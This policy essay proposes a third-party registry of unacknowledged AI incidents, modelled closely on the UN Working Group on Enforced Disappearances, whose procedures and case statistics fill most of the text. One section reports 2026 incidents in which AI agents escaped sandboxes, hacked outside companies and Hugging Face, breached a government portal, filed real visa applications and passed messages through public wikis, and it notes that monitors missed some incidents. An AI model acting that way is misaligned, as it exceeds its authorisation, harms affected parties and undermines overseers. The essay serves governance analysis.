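# A UN-style registry for AI incidents that developers do not acknowledge

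## The UN Working Group, AI incidents and the idea of a registry

The Working Group on Enforced or Involuntary Disappearances is a panel of five independent experts in the UN human rights system. Since 1980 it has received reports of people who vanished after agents of a state seized them. It sends each case to the government concerned, asks for an investigation, and keeps the case on its list until someone establishes where the person is or what happened to them. It cannot compel an answer and does not decide who was guilty.

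A third party could keep a similar list for artificial intelligence. During 2026, AI systems repeatedly took unauthorised actions on other people's computers, and the public often learned of them late. The register would list incidents of this kind that the companies behind the systems have not acknowledged. Its keeper would put each incident to the company and leave the entry open until the company answered. In both settings, the party that holds the records keeps silent while those seeking an answer have fragments of evidence, though nothing the AI systems did was comparable in gravity to abduction and murder by a state.

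### What an enforced disappearance is

The Working Group takes its definition from the Declaration on the Protection of All Persons from Enforced Disappearance, which the UN General Assembly proclaimed on 18 December 1992. The definition has three elements, which appear separately in OHCHR's *Enforced or Involuntary Disappearances*, a fact sheet from the Office of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights:

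- *Deprivation of liberty.* Someone arrests, detains or abducts a person against that person's will. The arrest may have been lawful at the start.
- *State involvement.* Those responsible are government officials of any branch or level, or private persons or groups who act on the government's behalf or with its support, consent or acquiescence.
- *Refusal to acknowledge.* Officials afterwards refuse to admit that they took the person, or to disclose the person's fate or whereabouts.

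The Declaration adds that this places the victim outside the protection of the law. The Working Group treats this loss of protection as a consequence of the crime, so a family does not have to show that the captors intended it. The requirement of state involvement excludes kidnappings by insurgents fighting the government, since the state's duty in those cases is to investigate and punish. A state remains responsible for disappearances it was involved in, even after a change of government.

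A disappearance differs from an ordinary detention, lawful or not, because the state refuses to acknowledge the detention or disclose the person's fate or whereabouts. That refusal can end, and the Working Group's role in the case ends once the person's fate or whereabouts are clear, although the state must still prosecute those responsible and compensate the family. An AI incident that a company will not confirm also involves both an event and a refusal to acknowledge it, and a registry would deal mainly with the refusal.

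### Argentina and the founding of the Working Group

A military junta took power in Argentina on 24 March 1976 and ruled until 1983. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights visited in 1979 and described the detentions in its *Report on the Situation of Human Rights in Argentina* (1980). Groups of six to twenty armed men would arrive at a home or workplace in several unmarked cars. When relatives or witnesses called the local police, the police usually answered that they could not intervene. Families then asked the courts, without success, for habeas corpus, an order to bring a detained person before a judge. In one petition to the Supreme Court on behalf of 1,542 missing people, 1,221 petitioners stated that the authorities had invariably reported no record of a detention.

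The case of Silvia Angélica Corazza de Sánchez illustrates these denials. Armed men in civilian dress took her in Buenos Aires on 19 May 1977, when she was two months pregnant. Seven months later, according to the complaint, three members of the police or security forces accompanied her to her mother's home, where she handed over her five-day-old daughter and left with them. In September 1978 the government replied that it had no record of her detention and that the police were looking for her. The Inter-American Commission did not accept that this refuted the complaint.

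Fourteen women whose relatives had disappeared started the group that became the Mothers of the Plaza de Mayo, named after the square across from the presidential palace where they gathered every week. Their president, Azucena Villaflor, became one of the disappeared herself. The families had few options at the United Nations. The Commission on Human Rights, the intergovernmental body then responsible for human rights, had set up a special inquiry for Chile in 1975, but Argentina's junta had learned from Chile's experience and had the support of powerful countries, so the families were left with a confidential complaints procedure. *Argentina and the heavy weight of the past*, a history of the country's part in the UN system, recounts that complaints from after the 1976 coup reached the full Commission only in 1980, when most of the disappearances had already happened.

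In December 1978 the General Assembly expressed concern at disappearances in various parts of the world and asked the Commission to consider them. On 29 February 1980 the Commission adopted resolution 20 (XXXVI) without a vote, creating a working group of five of its members to serve as individual experts for one year. The UN has regularly renewed the mandate since. The mandate formally covered every country, but its purpose was plainly to deal with Argentina, whose government opposed it.

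That worldwide scope had practical value. In September 1980, Chile's government refused to cooperate with general UN procedures as long as the UN kept a separate procedure for Chile alone, which the government called discriminatory. A company could make the same objection to a list of AI incidents that covered only that company.

The Group's first report, the UN Commission on Human Rights' *Report of the Working Group on enforced or involuntary disappearances* (1981), covers information on some 11,000 to 13,000 cases, about 7,000 to 9,000 of them Argentine. The members studied 500 of the Argentine reports in detail. Close relatives had written the great majority, and most claimed first-hand knowledge of the arrest. In most of the cases before the Group, governments had neither accepted responsibility nor accounted for what had happened. The Group nonetheless made no findings of responsibility,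 and gave priority to the families' requests for news. In *The case of Argentina* (2017), Estela de Carlotto of the Grandmothers of the Plaza de Mayo, who searched for children born to the disappeared, also describes the mandate as helping relatives find out what had happened. At the time, she writes, diplomats of the dictatorships were calling the mothers crazy.

### Frontier developers and the incidents of 2026

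A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models, which can write text and code, search the web and operate other software. American examples include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Much of what these companies build now runs as agents. An agent is a model with a task and tools, such as a web browser, and it can carry out a long series of steps without a person approving each one. Developers often test agents in sandboxes, which are closed-off environments meant to keep them away from real systems.

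For the registry, an AI incident is an event in which a developer's model caused harm or acted beyond its authorisation during training, testing, internal use or public use. An incident is unacknowledged if outside evidence points to it and the developer has not publicly confirmed the incident as its own.

In the incidents that came to light in 2026, AI agents escaped test environments, broke into other outside systems and acted on live websites. OpenAI's agents escaped from sandboxes and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source AI models. In two other cases, the delay in disclosure was as notable as the break-in. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI waited a month before telling the Australian government that an agent had breached its Medicare statistics portal, and then wrote to a general public inbox. Google's Gemini hacked three companies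 during an outside laboratory's test, and Google made this public nearly two months later, when a newspaper asked. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was meant to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model filed 20 incomplete visa applications on the real State Department site.

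The public learned of such events only through independent research, the AI companies, the companies that agents had breached, and government evaluators, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief by Zaheed Kara for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. Anthropic, for instance, reported the visa applications to the government itself. Four outside researchers, named in Willison's *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (2026), discovered that OpenAI agents had been exchanging messages on public wikis. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, searched its own sites and announced in October that it had found unapproved edits and failed attempts to exploit a note-taking tool. It believes that OpenAI operated the agents responsible, according to Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026). Wikimedia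 is an example of an affected party, a person or organisation outside the developer whose systems, data or interests an incident touched.

No US federal law clearly requires a developer to report an agent's escape. California gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", but it defines the term narrowly, and Fischer and Presta find that no escape so far has clearly met the definition. Laws in New York and Illinois that take effect at the beginning of 2027 use essentially the same definition but set a 72-hour deadline. The European Union's AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents", but it remains unclear whether even the Hugging Face breach was one.

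A developer's silence may also be innocent, because the developer may not know about the incident. *Deviant Machines* (2026), a paper on AI misbehaviour, borrows the criminologists' term "dark figure" for incidents missing from the public record. OpenAI's monitors covered 20 percent of samples in the runs behind two of the cases it reported, and Anthropic's first scan missed one of four incidents. Outsiders sometimes found more. The research group Transluce used traces on the public internet to move the earliest known agent activity from May back to March 2026, and possibly to November 2025. The UN definition refers to a refusal, and a company that has not noticed an incident has not refused anything. This is a weakness in the analogy, but it also gives a registry a useful role, since a developer might first learn of an incident from the registry's letter.

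### Whether such a registry exists

The mothers in Buenos Aires had strong reason to keep asking about their missing children, but a website owner who finds traces of an AI agent may mistake them for spam, delete them and forget about them. If no one like a family member is pursuing the case, could a third party list the incidents that developers do not acknowledge and press for answers?

Several public lists of AI incidents already exist. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from the public and groups news reports under numbered incidents. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) consolidates 487 public disclosures about AI agents into records without duplicates, which it presents as a selection rather than a census. The Vienna Agentic Incidents Database held 30 incidents since 2022 when Mawson wrote *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time* (2026). *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which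 compares 1,901 recorded incidents with companies' own filings, warns that incident databases depend on media coverage, over-represent large English-speaking firms, and mix allegations with established facts. Mixing the two is tolerable in a research catalogue, but not in a list meant to tell a named company that it owes an explanation.

The nearest existing practice is Transluce's *Incident Investigations*, a series of posts on agent activity that people have spotted on the public internet. An October 2026 entry concerns what may be agents searching historical newspapers across five archives, with the note "Model and operator unknown." The entry is close to an open case, but there is nobody yet to send it to.

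There are also many proposals for new reporting systems, but most differ in design from a UN-style registry. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) describes the usual design, in which companies, users, victims and others who know of an incident report it to an institution that is responsible for AI products or oversees them. Kara's seven recommendations at GovAI would strengthen mandatory systems of this type, for instance by adding near misses and requiring independent investigation of serious events. In October 2026 Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an international reporting pilot so that countries and companies could learn from each other's failures (AsiaOne, *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety*, 2026). *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026)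 calls for independent reporting on open models and agents, which is closer to the registry, but its aim is still reporting.

Nobody seems to have proposed a standing list of unacknowledged AI incidents whose keeper asks the developer about each one and keeps the case open until the developer answers, so the registry is hypothetical. The argument for modelling it on the Working Group is that most incident reporting depends on someone being willing to disclose what happened, whereas the UN procedure developed to deal with governments that were unwilling to do so.

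### Five premises

The UN procedure rests on five premises. Where one of them fails for AI incidents, the registry needs another rule in its place.

1. *Cases can be defined.* A disappearance has a natural unit: one person, with a name, a date and a place. Thousands of edits to a wiki by many copies of the same model could count as one case or as thousands. Someone also has to decide how long a developer may say nothing before its silence counts.

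2. *Someone files them.* Relatives did this for the Working Group, which conceded in its first report that it had no time, staff or resources to search out cases that nobody had submitted. A registry that waited for filings in the same way might stay nearly empty.

3. *They can be proved.* The Argentine abductions were conspicuous. Of 488 reports from the years 1975 to 1979 that the Group analysed, 203 describe an arrest in front of other people. Witnesses to an AI incident see web traffic or strange edits, and attribution, which means showing which developer's model was responsible, may depend on logs that only the developer has. Even Wikimedia, investigating its own sites, could offer no more than a belief about whose agents they were.

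4. *The accused party answers.* Governments belong to the organisation that is asking, and some still ignored the Group in its first year. A private registry would have no such tie to a developer. It would have publicity, which can work quickly: OpenAI acknowledged the wiki activity on 5 September, a day after the researchers' findings came out, as recorded in Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026).

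5. *They can be resolved.* One fact settles a disappearance for the Working Group's purposes, namely where the person is or what became of him or her, and even so most of its cases remain open. It is less obvious what fact would settle an AI incident. A developer might admit that the agent was its own and still not know why the agent acted as it did, or the logs that would explain it might no longer exist.

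## How the Working Group handles a case

A case begins when a source, either the missing person's family or someone acting for it, reports a disappearance to the Working Group. The Group checks the report before sending it to the government. If the government replies with detailed information, the Group forwards the reply to the source, who has six months to contest it.

The Group sets its own rules, which it published in *Methods of work of the Working Group on Enforced or Involuntary Disappearances* (2014). It adopted a revised version at a session in Santiago in February 2023, according to its report on that session, *Comunicaciones transmitidas, casos examinados, observaciones y otras actividades realizadas* (2023). The 2009 OHCHR fact sheet explains the reasons for many of the rules. Recent reports show that the Group still follows the same steps but applies them to more kinds of cases.

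On 11 May 2023 armed officers, apparently from Egypt's National Security Agency, arrested Moaaz al-Sharqawy at his home. The Group sent his case to the Egyptian government under its urgent procedure. By the end of its September session, less than five months after the arrest, the Group had marked the case as clarified because sources reported that he was in prison. Both decisions appear in the Group's report on that session, *Communications transmitted, cases examined, observations made and other activities conducted* (2023).

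### Admission

Every report must originate with the missing person's family or friends, who can file it themselves or through a representative, a human rights organisation, a government or another reliable channel. Northeastern University School of Law's *Working Group on Enforced or Involuntary Disappearances*, a guide for people preparing a complaint, states that organisations need the family's consent and must be able to handle later correspondence about the case. That correspondence matters because a case can stay open for decades, and the Group relies on the source to judge any answer the government eventually gives.

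The Group does not accept anonymous reports. Senders must submit reports in writing and identify themselves clearly, but they can ask the Group to keep their identity confidential, which gives some protection to relatives who fear reprisals.

The fact sheet lists the minimum contents of a report:

1. The person's full name and, if possible, age, gender, nationality and occupation.
2. The day, month and year of the arrest or abduction, or of the last sighting. An approximate date is enough if someone last saw the person in a detention centre.
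3. The place, or at least the town or village.
4. The parties presumed to have taken the person or to be holding him or her.
5. The steps that the family has taken to find the person, or at least an indication that its efforts failed or led nowhere.

In al-Sharqawy's case, the session report gives the first four in a single sentence. The details are meant to give the government enough to start a meaningful investigation. They are not proof, and the family only has to say whom it presumes responsible.

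Many international complaints procedures require people to exhaust domestic remedies, which means going through their own country's courts first. The Working Group does not, because its purpose is humanitarian, and such a rule would have kept Argentine families waiting on courts that were turning them away. A family can also take the same case to a body such as the European Court of Human Rights or the Inter-American Commission while the Working Group is dealing with it.

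The Working Group also has no time limit on the cases it takes. In September 2023 it sent North Korea the cases of 20 people allegedly abducted during the Korean War of 1950 to 1953, and reminded the government that a state's duty to search for a disappeared person continues.

The Group turns away reports in which the victim has been found dead, because it would have nothing left to ask about the person's fate. It can still raise the death with the government in a more general letter. In 2009 it left disappearances in international armed conflicts to the International Committee of the Red Cross, but its practice has since changed. In December 2022 it sent Azerbaijan the case of Vazgen Andreasyan, a 19-year-old Armenian soldier who went missing when Azerbaijani special forces took his military post. Since 2019 it has also taken up comparable abductions by some armed groups and unrecognised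 authorities.

If officials of several countries took part in a disappearance, the Group writes to all the governments involved but counts the case only once, under the country where the person was arrested or last seen. If a woman is presumed to have given birth in secret detention, the Group mentions the baby in her case, and opens a separate case for the baby if witnesses report the birth. The Group also deletes duplicates, including eight in the year to May 2025.

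### Transmission

The Group examines newly reported cases at three private sessions a year. Under the standard procedure, its chair then asks the government to investigate and inform the Group of the results, in a letter sent through the country's permanent mission to the UN in Geneva. One standard-procedure case from September 2023 concerned Víctor Manuel González Millones, whom police allegedly detained in Chile in 1984.

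The Group uses its urgent procedure if the disappearance took place within three months before the report arrived, because the person may still be alive and in danger. The chair can authorise the letter between sessions, and the Group sends it directly to the foreign minister by the fastest available means. The Group also tells the source that it has sent the letter, to encourage the source to contact the authorities.

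The urgent procedure has grown since 2009, when the chair could send a case up to a year old between sessions if it was connected to one from the previous three months. The UN Working Group on Enforced or Involuntary Disappearances (2025) now counts such linked cases as urgent, and notes that its methods of work allow it to use the urgent procedure in other situations too. It used the procedure for nearly three-quarters of the cases it sent to governments in the year to May 2025.

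Two cases from Bahrain illustrate how quickly the procedure can move. Husain Marzooq and Mohamed Ramadhan were held at Jau prison, where a raid on 14 May 2023 escalated into violence. Guards or other officials then allegedly moved them from their cells to an unknown location. The Group sent both cases to the government on 24 May. Sources clarified them the same day, reporting that the two men were back in their cell. The government's own information arrived on 7 August. The dates do not show whether the Group's letter affected the men's return, which is a common difficulty in judging the procedure.

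If a government does not reply, the Group reminds it. The fact sheet describes three regular notices:

- After each session, the Group informs governments in writing of its decisions on disappearances in their countries.
- At least once a year, it reminds each government of the total number of its unclarified cases.
- Twice a year, it reminds governments of urgent cases from the previous six months that remain unclarified.

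A government can also ask for summaries of its cases at any time, so a new administration can find out which cases it has inherited. The reminders carry no penalty, but they prevent a case from lapsing just because a government has ignored it.

### The government's reply and the six-month rule

Before a government's reply can clarify a case, the Group must decide whether it contains enough detail about the person's fate or whereabouts. Bolivia's government sent information on 3 July 2023 that the Group found insufficient for 26 cases, which stayed open, but sufficient for two others to go to the next stage. The Group had earlier found a Chinese reply on 38 people from Xinjiang insufficient. It applies the same test to information from sources, and in September 2023 it found what they had sent on five Bangladeshi cases insufficient.

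If the government's reply passes, the Group sends it to the source and applies what it calls the six-month rule. There are three possible outcomes:

- The source does not respond within six months, and the Group considers the case clarified.
- The source contests the reply on grounds that the Group finds unreasonable, and the Group again considers the case clarified.
- The source contests the reply on reasonable grounds. The Group informs the government and asks it to comment, and the case remains outstanding.

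If a government answers that a missing man died in a named hospital on a given date, his sister might reply that the hospital had closed years earlier, or that the death certificate belongs to someone else. Those would seem to be reasonable grounds, but saying only that she distrusts the government probably would not be. The fact sheet does not define "reasonable", so the five experts decide.

The rule lets the family respond before the government's account can settle the case, and it prevents a source who has stopped answering letters from keeping a case open forever. But it treats silence as acceptance, and a family may be silent because it has moved, never received the letter, or is afraid to contradict the authorities. The Group can correct some of the resulting errors later by reopening the case.

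Even a satisfactory answer may take about a year to remove a case from the list, and in the meantime the annual report has a separate column for it, headed "possible clarification". Argentina, for example, provided information on four cases on 1 March 2023, and the Group's decision to apply the six-month rule to them appears in the report on its September session.

The Working Group does not need a waiting period when the source itself reports that the person has been found. Al-Sharqawy's case ended this way, as did most of the others clarified in that session's report. Sources provided the information for 26 of the 32.

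### How cases leave the list, and how they return

The Group uses three terms for cases that it no longer actively pursues. The fact sheet gives a different test for each:

- *Clarified.* Someone has clearly established the person's fate or whereabouts, or the source has not reasonably contested the government's reply within six months. The information can come from the government, the family, a non-governmental organisation or a fact-finding mission, and it does not matter whether the person is alive or dead.
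- *Closed.* The competent authority under national law has pronounced on a presumption of death, and the relatives and other interested parties agree. Nobody has to have found the person.
- *Discontinued.* The family has freely and indisputably stated that it does not want to pursue the case. The Group can also discontinue a case if the source no longer exists or cannot follow it up, and attempts to reach other sources have failed.

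The test for closure gives relatives a veto. Without this veto, a government could empty its list by declaring everyone on it dead. Relatives who agree to closure still keep their right to reparation and to the truth about what happened. A family might accept a declaration of death because, for example, it cannot draw a pension without a death certificate.

The Group is meant to discontinue cases only in exceptional circumstances, and it discontinued just one, concerning Egypt, in the year to May 2025. If a source can no longer be reached, the Group has to look for another before discontinuing a case. A case can therefore remain outstanding for decades without anyone actively working on it, which is partly why the list is so long.

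Any of the three decisions can be reversed. The Group reopens a case if the source provides well-documented information that the decision was mistaken because the government's reply was about a different person, did not correspond to the reported situation, or did not reach the source within the six-month period. The Group then sends the case to the government again, puts it back among the unclarified cases and explains the error in its public report. In early 2024, for instance, it reopened a Belarusian case that it had closed based on information from the government.

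A clarified case may still involve serious abuses. The Group stopped pursuing al-Sharqawy's disappearance once it accepted that he was in prison, whether or not his imprisonment was lawful. If a reply shows that someone is in arbitrary detention or has died under torture, the Group or the relatives can take the case to another UN human rights procedure.

### Letters about wider problems and reprisals

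Besides individual cases, the Group sends governments several other kinds of letter. It often writes them jointly with other "special procedures", the independent experts and working groups who report to the UN Human Rights Council on particular subjects or countries. The table gives the Group's figures for 11 May 2024 to 2 May 2025.

| Type of letter | Subject | Number sent |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent appeal | People who have disappeared, or who are in detention and at risk of disappearing | 24 |
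| Prompt intervention letter | Threats or reprisals against relatives, witnesses, lawyers, human rights defenders and others concerned with disappearances | 3 |
| Allegation letter | Alleged obstacles to carrying out the 1992 Declaration, raised jointly with other special procedures | 74 |
| General allegation | Alleged obstacles to carrying out the Declaration, often a pattern across many cases | 9 |
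| Other letter | Bills, laws, policies and practices that fall short of international human rights standards | 5 |

For a general allegation, the Group summarises what it has heard from relatives and non-governmental organisations, and invites the government to comment. Its September 2023 allegation on Egypt describes people who disappear for days, weeks or months and reappear when the authorities have to bring them before a prosecutor. Some of them later disappear again. A general allegation lets the Group raise this practice as a whole. Handling cases one at a time can understate it, because each reappearance may clarify a case, so a government that regularly holds people in secret for a few weeks could have a fairly short list of outstanding cases.

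Allegation letters can concern much more specific events. In July 2023 the Group and other experts wrote to Argentina about a grant of land to River Plate, a football club. The land had belonged to the Navy's mechanics school, which many witnesses have linked to the last dictatorship's system of disappearances and killings. The letter alleged that the authorities had not sufficiently consulted victims. The government replied two months later.

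Prompt intervention letters ask a government to protect relatives and witnesses who are under threat. The Group has no means of protecting them itself, and it has little to work with if they are too frightened to report a disappearance or dispute a reply. Two of the three letters in the table went to Pakistan and one to Honduras.

The Group can come under attack too. In December 2022 it sent Bangladesh a joint allegation letter about an alleged media smear campaign against Odhikar, a human rights organisation, and the harassment of members of another group, Maayer Daak. The letter also expressed concern that several media outlets were reportedly trying to undermine the credibility of the Group's humanitarian procedure. The government replied, and the Group said it hoped for a constructive dialogue. Asking for information without accusing anyone may make it easier to answer, but it evidently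 does not prevent hostility.

### Country visits and public reports

The Group can visit a country only if the government invites it. It often asks for an invitation after receiving many serious and credible reports. During a visit, members meet officials, relatives, lawyers and non-governmental organisations, which can help to clarify individual cases. Afterwards, they publish a report with recommendations.

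Invitations can take a long time. In the year to May 2025, the Group asked to visit Israel and repeated earlier requests to 13 other countries, including China, Russia and Iran. Bangladesh, Canada and Guatemala responded positively. The visit to Guatemala took place more than a year later, from 23 June to 2 July 2026 (Impunity Watch, 2026). Two members of the Group led the delegation. It met President Bernardo Arévalo, representatives of the Supreme Court and the public prosecutor's office, and victims' relatives, and travelled to four departments outside the capital.

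A lack of money can stop a visit even when the government has agreed to it. The Group is entitled to two country visits a year, but in the year to May 2025 it made only one, to Lithuania. A UN cash shortage prevented a visit to South Korea planned for June 2025. Some years after a visit, the Group checks whether the government has followed its recommendations. It published such an assessment for Cyprus in 2025, three years after its visit.

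Most of what the Group does eventually becomes public. It publishes a report on each session, which usually names the missing people, although it withholds some names. The report on the session that ended on 27 September 2023 is dated 6 December. Letters to governments and any replies also go into a public database.

The Working Group compiles its decisions in an annual report to the Human Rights Council. A table lists each country's outstanding cases at the start of the year, new cases, clarified cases and outstanding cases at the end. Argentina, for example, had 3,061 cases at the start of the year to May 2025 and 3,059 at the end, after the Group added one and removed three. The table also shows how many letters of each kind a government received and how many it answered, so readers can see which governments have not replied. The Group presents the report to the Council in a debate with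 states. The Council scheduled the 2026 debate for 15 September.

This publicity is the closest thing the Group has to a sanction. How well it works depends on whether a government minds being listed, and a government that already has thousands of outstanding cases may not care much about one more.

### A humanitarian procedure

The UN Working Group on Enforced or Involuntary Disappearances describes itself as a channel of communication between families and governments. Its annual report (2023) gives its primary task as helping families determine the fate and whereabouts of their missing relatives, which it calls a humanitarian role. Much of its procedure follows from that role.

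Because the Group does not rule on guilt, it needs far less evidence than a court would. It only asks a government to investigate and report back, so a name, a date, a place and a plausible account of who took the person are enough for it to send a letter. If it had to prove each case first, it could seldom act within days, and it would never send a letter for many families, because the state holds the evidence. The low threshold is reasonable as long as everyone understands that a case on the list is an unproven allegation awaiting an answer.

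This also lets governments cooperate by saying where a prisoner is without first admitting that his detention was a crime. The Group will then take the case off its list unless the source reasonably objects. Families may find this too generous, because they can learn where a relative's body lies without the killers being identified, let alone punished.

Northeastern University School of Law notes that the Group does not issue decisions on individual complaints and cannot require a state to remedy a violation. It can write to a state, send reminders, request a visit and publish. A private registry of AI incidents could do much the same without special legal authority.

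The Working Group can write to any state, whatever human rights treaties that state has ratified, because the 1992 Declaration is a set of principles addressed to all states.

The Committee on Enforced Disappearances is a separate body that monitors the states that have joined a binding treaty, the 2006 International Convention for the Protection of All Persons from Enforced Disappearance. It can also ask those states to take urgent action to find someone. By 28 February 2026, it had registered more than 2,000 such requests, and 546 of the people concerned had been located, 427 of them alive, according to UN Geneva (2026).

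## What the Working Group has achieved

Between 1980 and 2 May 2025, the UN Working Group on Enforced or Involuntary Disappearances sent governments 62,904 cases. Of these, 49,664, or about 79 percent, were still outstanding on that date. In the final year it sent 1,278 new cases and clarified 233, about five and a half new cases for each one clarified. These figures come from the Working Group's 2025 annual report.

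The Working Group would have a poor record if its aim were to clear every outstanding case. But a few countries account for most of these cases, and a case can stay outstanding for reasons that have little to do with the Group's work or with the present government's willingness to answer.

### The totals

The share of cases outstanding has hardly changed since 2018, although their number has grown by more than 4,000.

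| Year to May | Cases sent since 1980 | Outstanding | Share outstanding | Clarified in the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 57,149 | 45,499 | 80% | 404 |
| 2023 | 60,703 | 47,774 | 79% | 80 |
| 2024 | 61,626 | 48,619 | 79% | 199 |
| 2025 | 62,904 | 49,664 | 79% | 233 |

The earlier rows draw on the Working Group's 2018 and 2024 reports and, for 2023, on *HRC54*, a summary by the human rights organisation Geneva International Centre for Justice (GICJ). The number of clarifications varies a great deal. It was 130 in the year to May 2017, according to the Working Group's report for that year, and three times as high a year later. UN Geneva's *Human Rights Council Holds Clustered Interactive Dialogue on Enforced Disappearances* (2018) reports that Bernard Duhaime, the Group's chair at the time, told states it had also sent 802 new cases in 2017–18. Even in that good year, the Group sent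 two new cases for each one it clarified.

Sri Lanka accounts for about half of all cases that have ever left the list. Excluding Sri Lanka, 87 percent of cases are outstanding. Iraq accounts for a third of the outstanding cases, and in the year to May 2025 the Group added one Iraqi case and clarified none. The table compares these two countries with four others. People count as alive if they were free or in detention when the Group clarified their case.

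| Country | Cases sent since 1980 | Outstanding | Share outstanding | Clarified: alive | Clarified: dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | 16,577 | 16,429 | 99% | 139 | 9 |
| Sri Lanka | 12,897 | 6,306 | 49% | 145 | 6,446 |
| Argentina | 3,445 | 3,059 | 89% | 44 | 342 |
| Chile | 910 | 784 | 86% | 2 | 124 |
| Egypt | 909 | 250 | 28% | 610 | 21 |
| North Korea | 477 | 477 | 100% | 0 | 0 |

Egypt has by far the lowest share of cases outstanding. Most of the Egyptians whose cases the Group clarified turned out to be in detention, as Moaaz al-Sharqawy was. Someone held in secret by the security services for a few weeks often reappears in a prison or courtroom, while a person whom soldiers killed in 1977 and buried in an unmarked place may never be found. The overall figure of 79 percent combines both situations, so it is a poor guide to what will happen to a new case.

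### Outstanding does not always mean denied

Chile returned to civilian government decades ago. It now has a national plan to search for the victims of its dictatorship, and the Working Group advises the government on carrying it out. Yet 784 Chilean cases remain outstanding because the fate of those people is still unknown. That is three fewer cases than a year earlier.

The Group has raised concerns that Argentina's current policies are harming the prosecution and commemoration of the dictatorship's crimes, and the government's replies have not satisfied it. But Argentina did reply to all three letters that the Group and other UN experts sent on such matters during the year. Its outstanding cases also have little in common with those of North Korea, to which the Group has sent 477 cases without clarifying any.

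A government can also respond often and still leave many cases unresolved. The Group praises China's high response rate, but 151 of the 319 Chinese cases remain outstanding. Egypt and Pakistan also send regular updates, but the Group finds that these often contain too little information to clarify a case.

The Group's list puts all of these under one heading. An AI incident registry that did the same would be unfair to some developers, because a company that had ignored every letter would look the same as one that had admitted an incident but could not explain it. The registry would need to record whether and how the developer had responded separately from whether the case was open.

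### Who found the answers

The Group clarified 233 cases in the year to May 2025. Governments supplied the decisive information for 62 of them and sources for the other 171. Imhof's analysis for the Geneva International Centre for Justice, *Stuck between Hope and Despair*, also stresses that governments provide too little information and that most clarifications come from elsewhere.

Governments supplied the information for 62 of the 233 clarifications, but 16 of those cases were recorded against Russia and the information came from the government of Ukraine. At most 46 clarifications, or about one in five, therefore came from the government that the Group had asked.

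Russia had stopped communicating with the Group. The Group still clarified 114 Russian cases that year, 98 of them through sources, which is almost half of all its clarifications. A case can still be clarified when the accused party is silent, if someone else can find out what happened. Sources also supplied 61 percent of the clarifications for the other countries, so the pattern is not due to Russia alone.

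Since 1980, governments have supplied the information for more than half of the clarified cases, including 6,551 from Sri Lanka's government alone. Argentina's government supplied it for 308 of 386 clarified cases, and Chile's for 104 of 126. Nearly all of those Chileans, and most of those Argentines, were dead. This may be because relatives can discover that a living prisoner has reappeared, but usually need official records or a forensic investigation to learn about a death many years ago.

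This division of labour is discouraging for an AI registry. A missing person may come home, telephone from a police station or send word through a released cellmate, and the family can then tell the Group. AI incidents have no equivalent source of information. The owner of a website can study its own logs but cannot search the developer's servers, and the agent will not later report where it has been. A registry that copied the UN procedure would be adopting a system that got about a fifth of its answers that year from the party being asked.

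Ukraine's role suggests a partial remedy, which is to look for others who hold relevant records. In an AI incident these might be a hosting company, a second affected party or an outside laboratory that ran the test. They could sometimes establish whose agent was involved, but would be less likely to know why it acted as it did.

### Cases against armed groups

The Working Group was set up to write to states, so its best precedent for writing to a company is the procedure it has used since 2019 for some non-state groups. By May 2025 it had sent 163 cases to seven of them:

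- the de facto authorities in Sana'a, the capital of Yemen (93)
- Hamas (22)
- the Syrian Democratic Council, in north-eastern Syria (18)
- the Libyan National Army (14)
- the self-proclaimed "Donetsk people's republic" (8)
- the Taliban in Afghanistan (4)
- the Restoration Council of Shan State, in Myanmar (4)

Eighty of these cases, or 49 percent, were outstanding, a much lower share than for states. This does not show that armed groups are more cooperative, because the numbers are small and the Group clarified only four such cases during the year, all with information from sources. Three concerned Hamas and one concerned the Libyan National Army.

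The 1992 definition requires the involvement of a state, so the Group had to adapt its rules for cases without it. It describes these cases as "tantamount to enforced disappearance" and leaves them out of the figures for the country concerned. It also states that sending a case implies no opinion about the legal status of the territory or its authorities. A registry could likewise state in its letters that a request for information implies no view on whether the developer broke the law.

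The precedent is limited, though, because all seven groups are or were armed organisations or political authorities that could hold prisoners. In that respect they are much more like governments than software companies. Writing to them has not always worked, even in Yemen, where UN staff are among the missing.

The Group has gone a little further toward addressing companies in its research. In its study of disappearances among people who defend land and the environment, it argues that private companies must respect human rights even beyond what domestic law requires, and it makes recommendations to businesses and financial institutions. But making general recommendations to an industry is very different from writing to one firm to ask about a specific event.

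### The backlog and the lack of money

The list of outstanding cases would be longer if the Group could review reports as fast as they arrive. In 2025 it had more than 8,000 unreviewed reports. If it accepted them all and sent them to governments at that year's rate, clearing them would take over six years, even if no new reports arrived.

The Group mentions this backlog in its discussion of Russia, which accounted for nearly half of the year's new cases, most of them connected with the war in Ukraine. It adds that a disappearance may already have ended by the time it examines the report, because the person has been released or confirmed dead. The urgent procedure helps only if someone reads the report promptly.

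The main cause is a shortage of cash at the UN, where member states do not always pay their contributions in full or on time. The Group warned in 2024 that it could not carry out all the tasks the Human Rights Council had given it, and repeated the warning a year later. By then, the shortage had prevented the planned visit to South Korea.

The Group receives voluntary contributions from France, South Korea, the Ford Foundation, and universities in California and Mexico City, among others. Thailand hosted its spring 2025 session in Bangkok. Thailand has 77 outstanding cases on the Group's list, and South Korea has four. There is no sign that their support affected the Group's decisions, but a registry that took money from AI developers would face the same question about its funders' influence.

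The UN's finances had not recovered by March 2026. UN Geneva (2026) reports that the committees monitoring human rights treaties were still waiting for confirmation of their second sessions that year, and some were still waiting for confirmation of their first. The UN High Commissioner for Human Rights had repeatedly warned that the system might reach a breaking point. These committees are separate from the Working Group but depend on the same budget.

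### Disappearances that never reach the list

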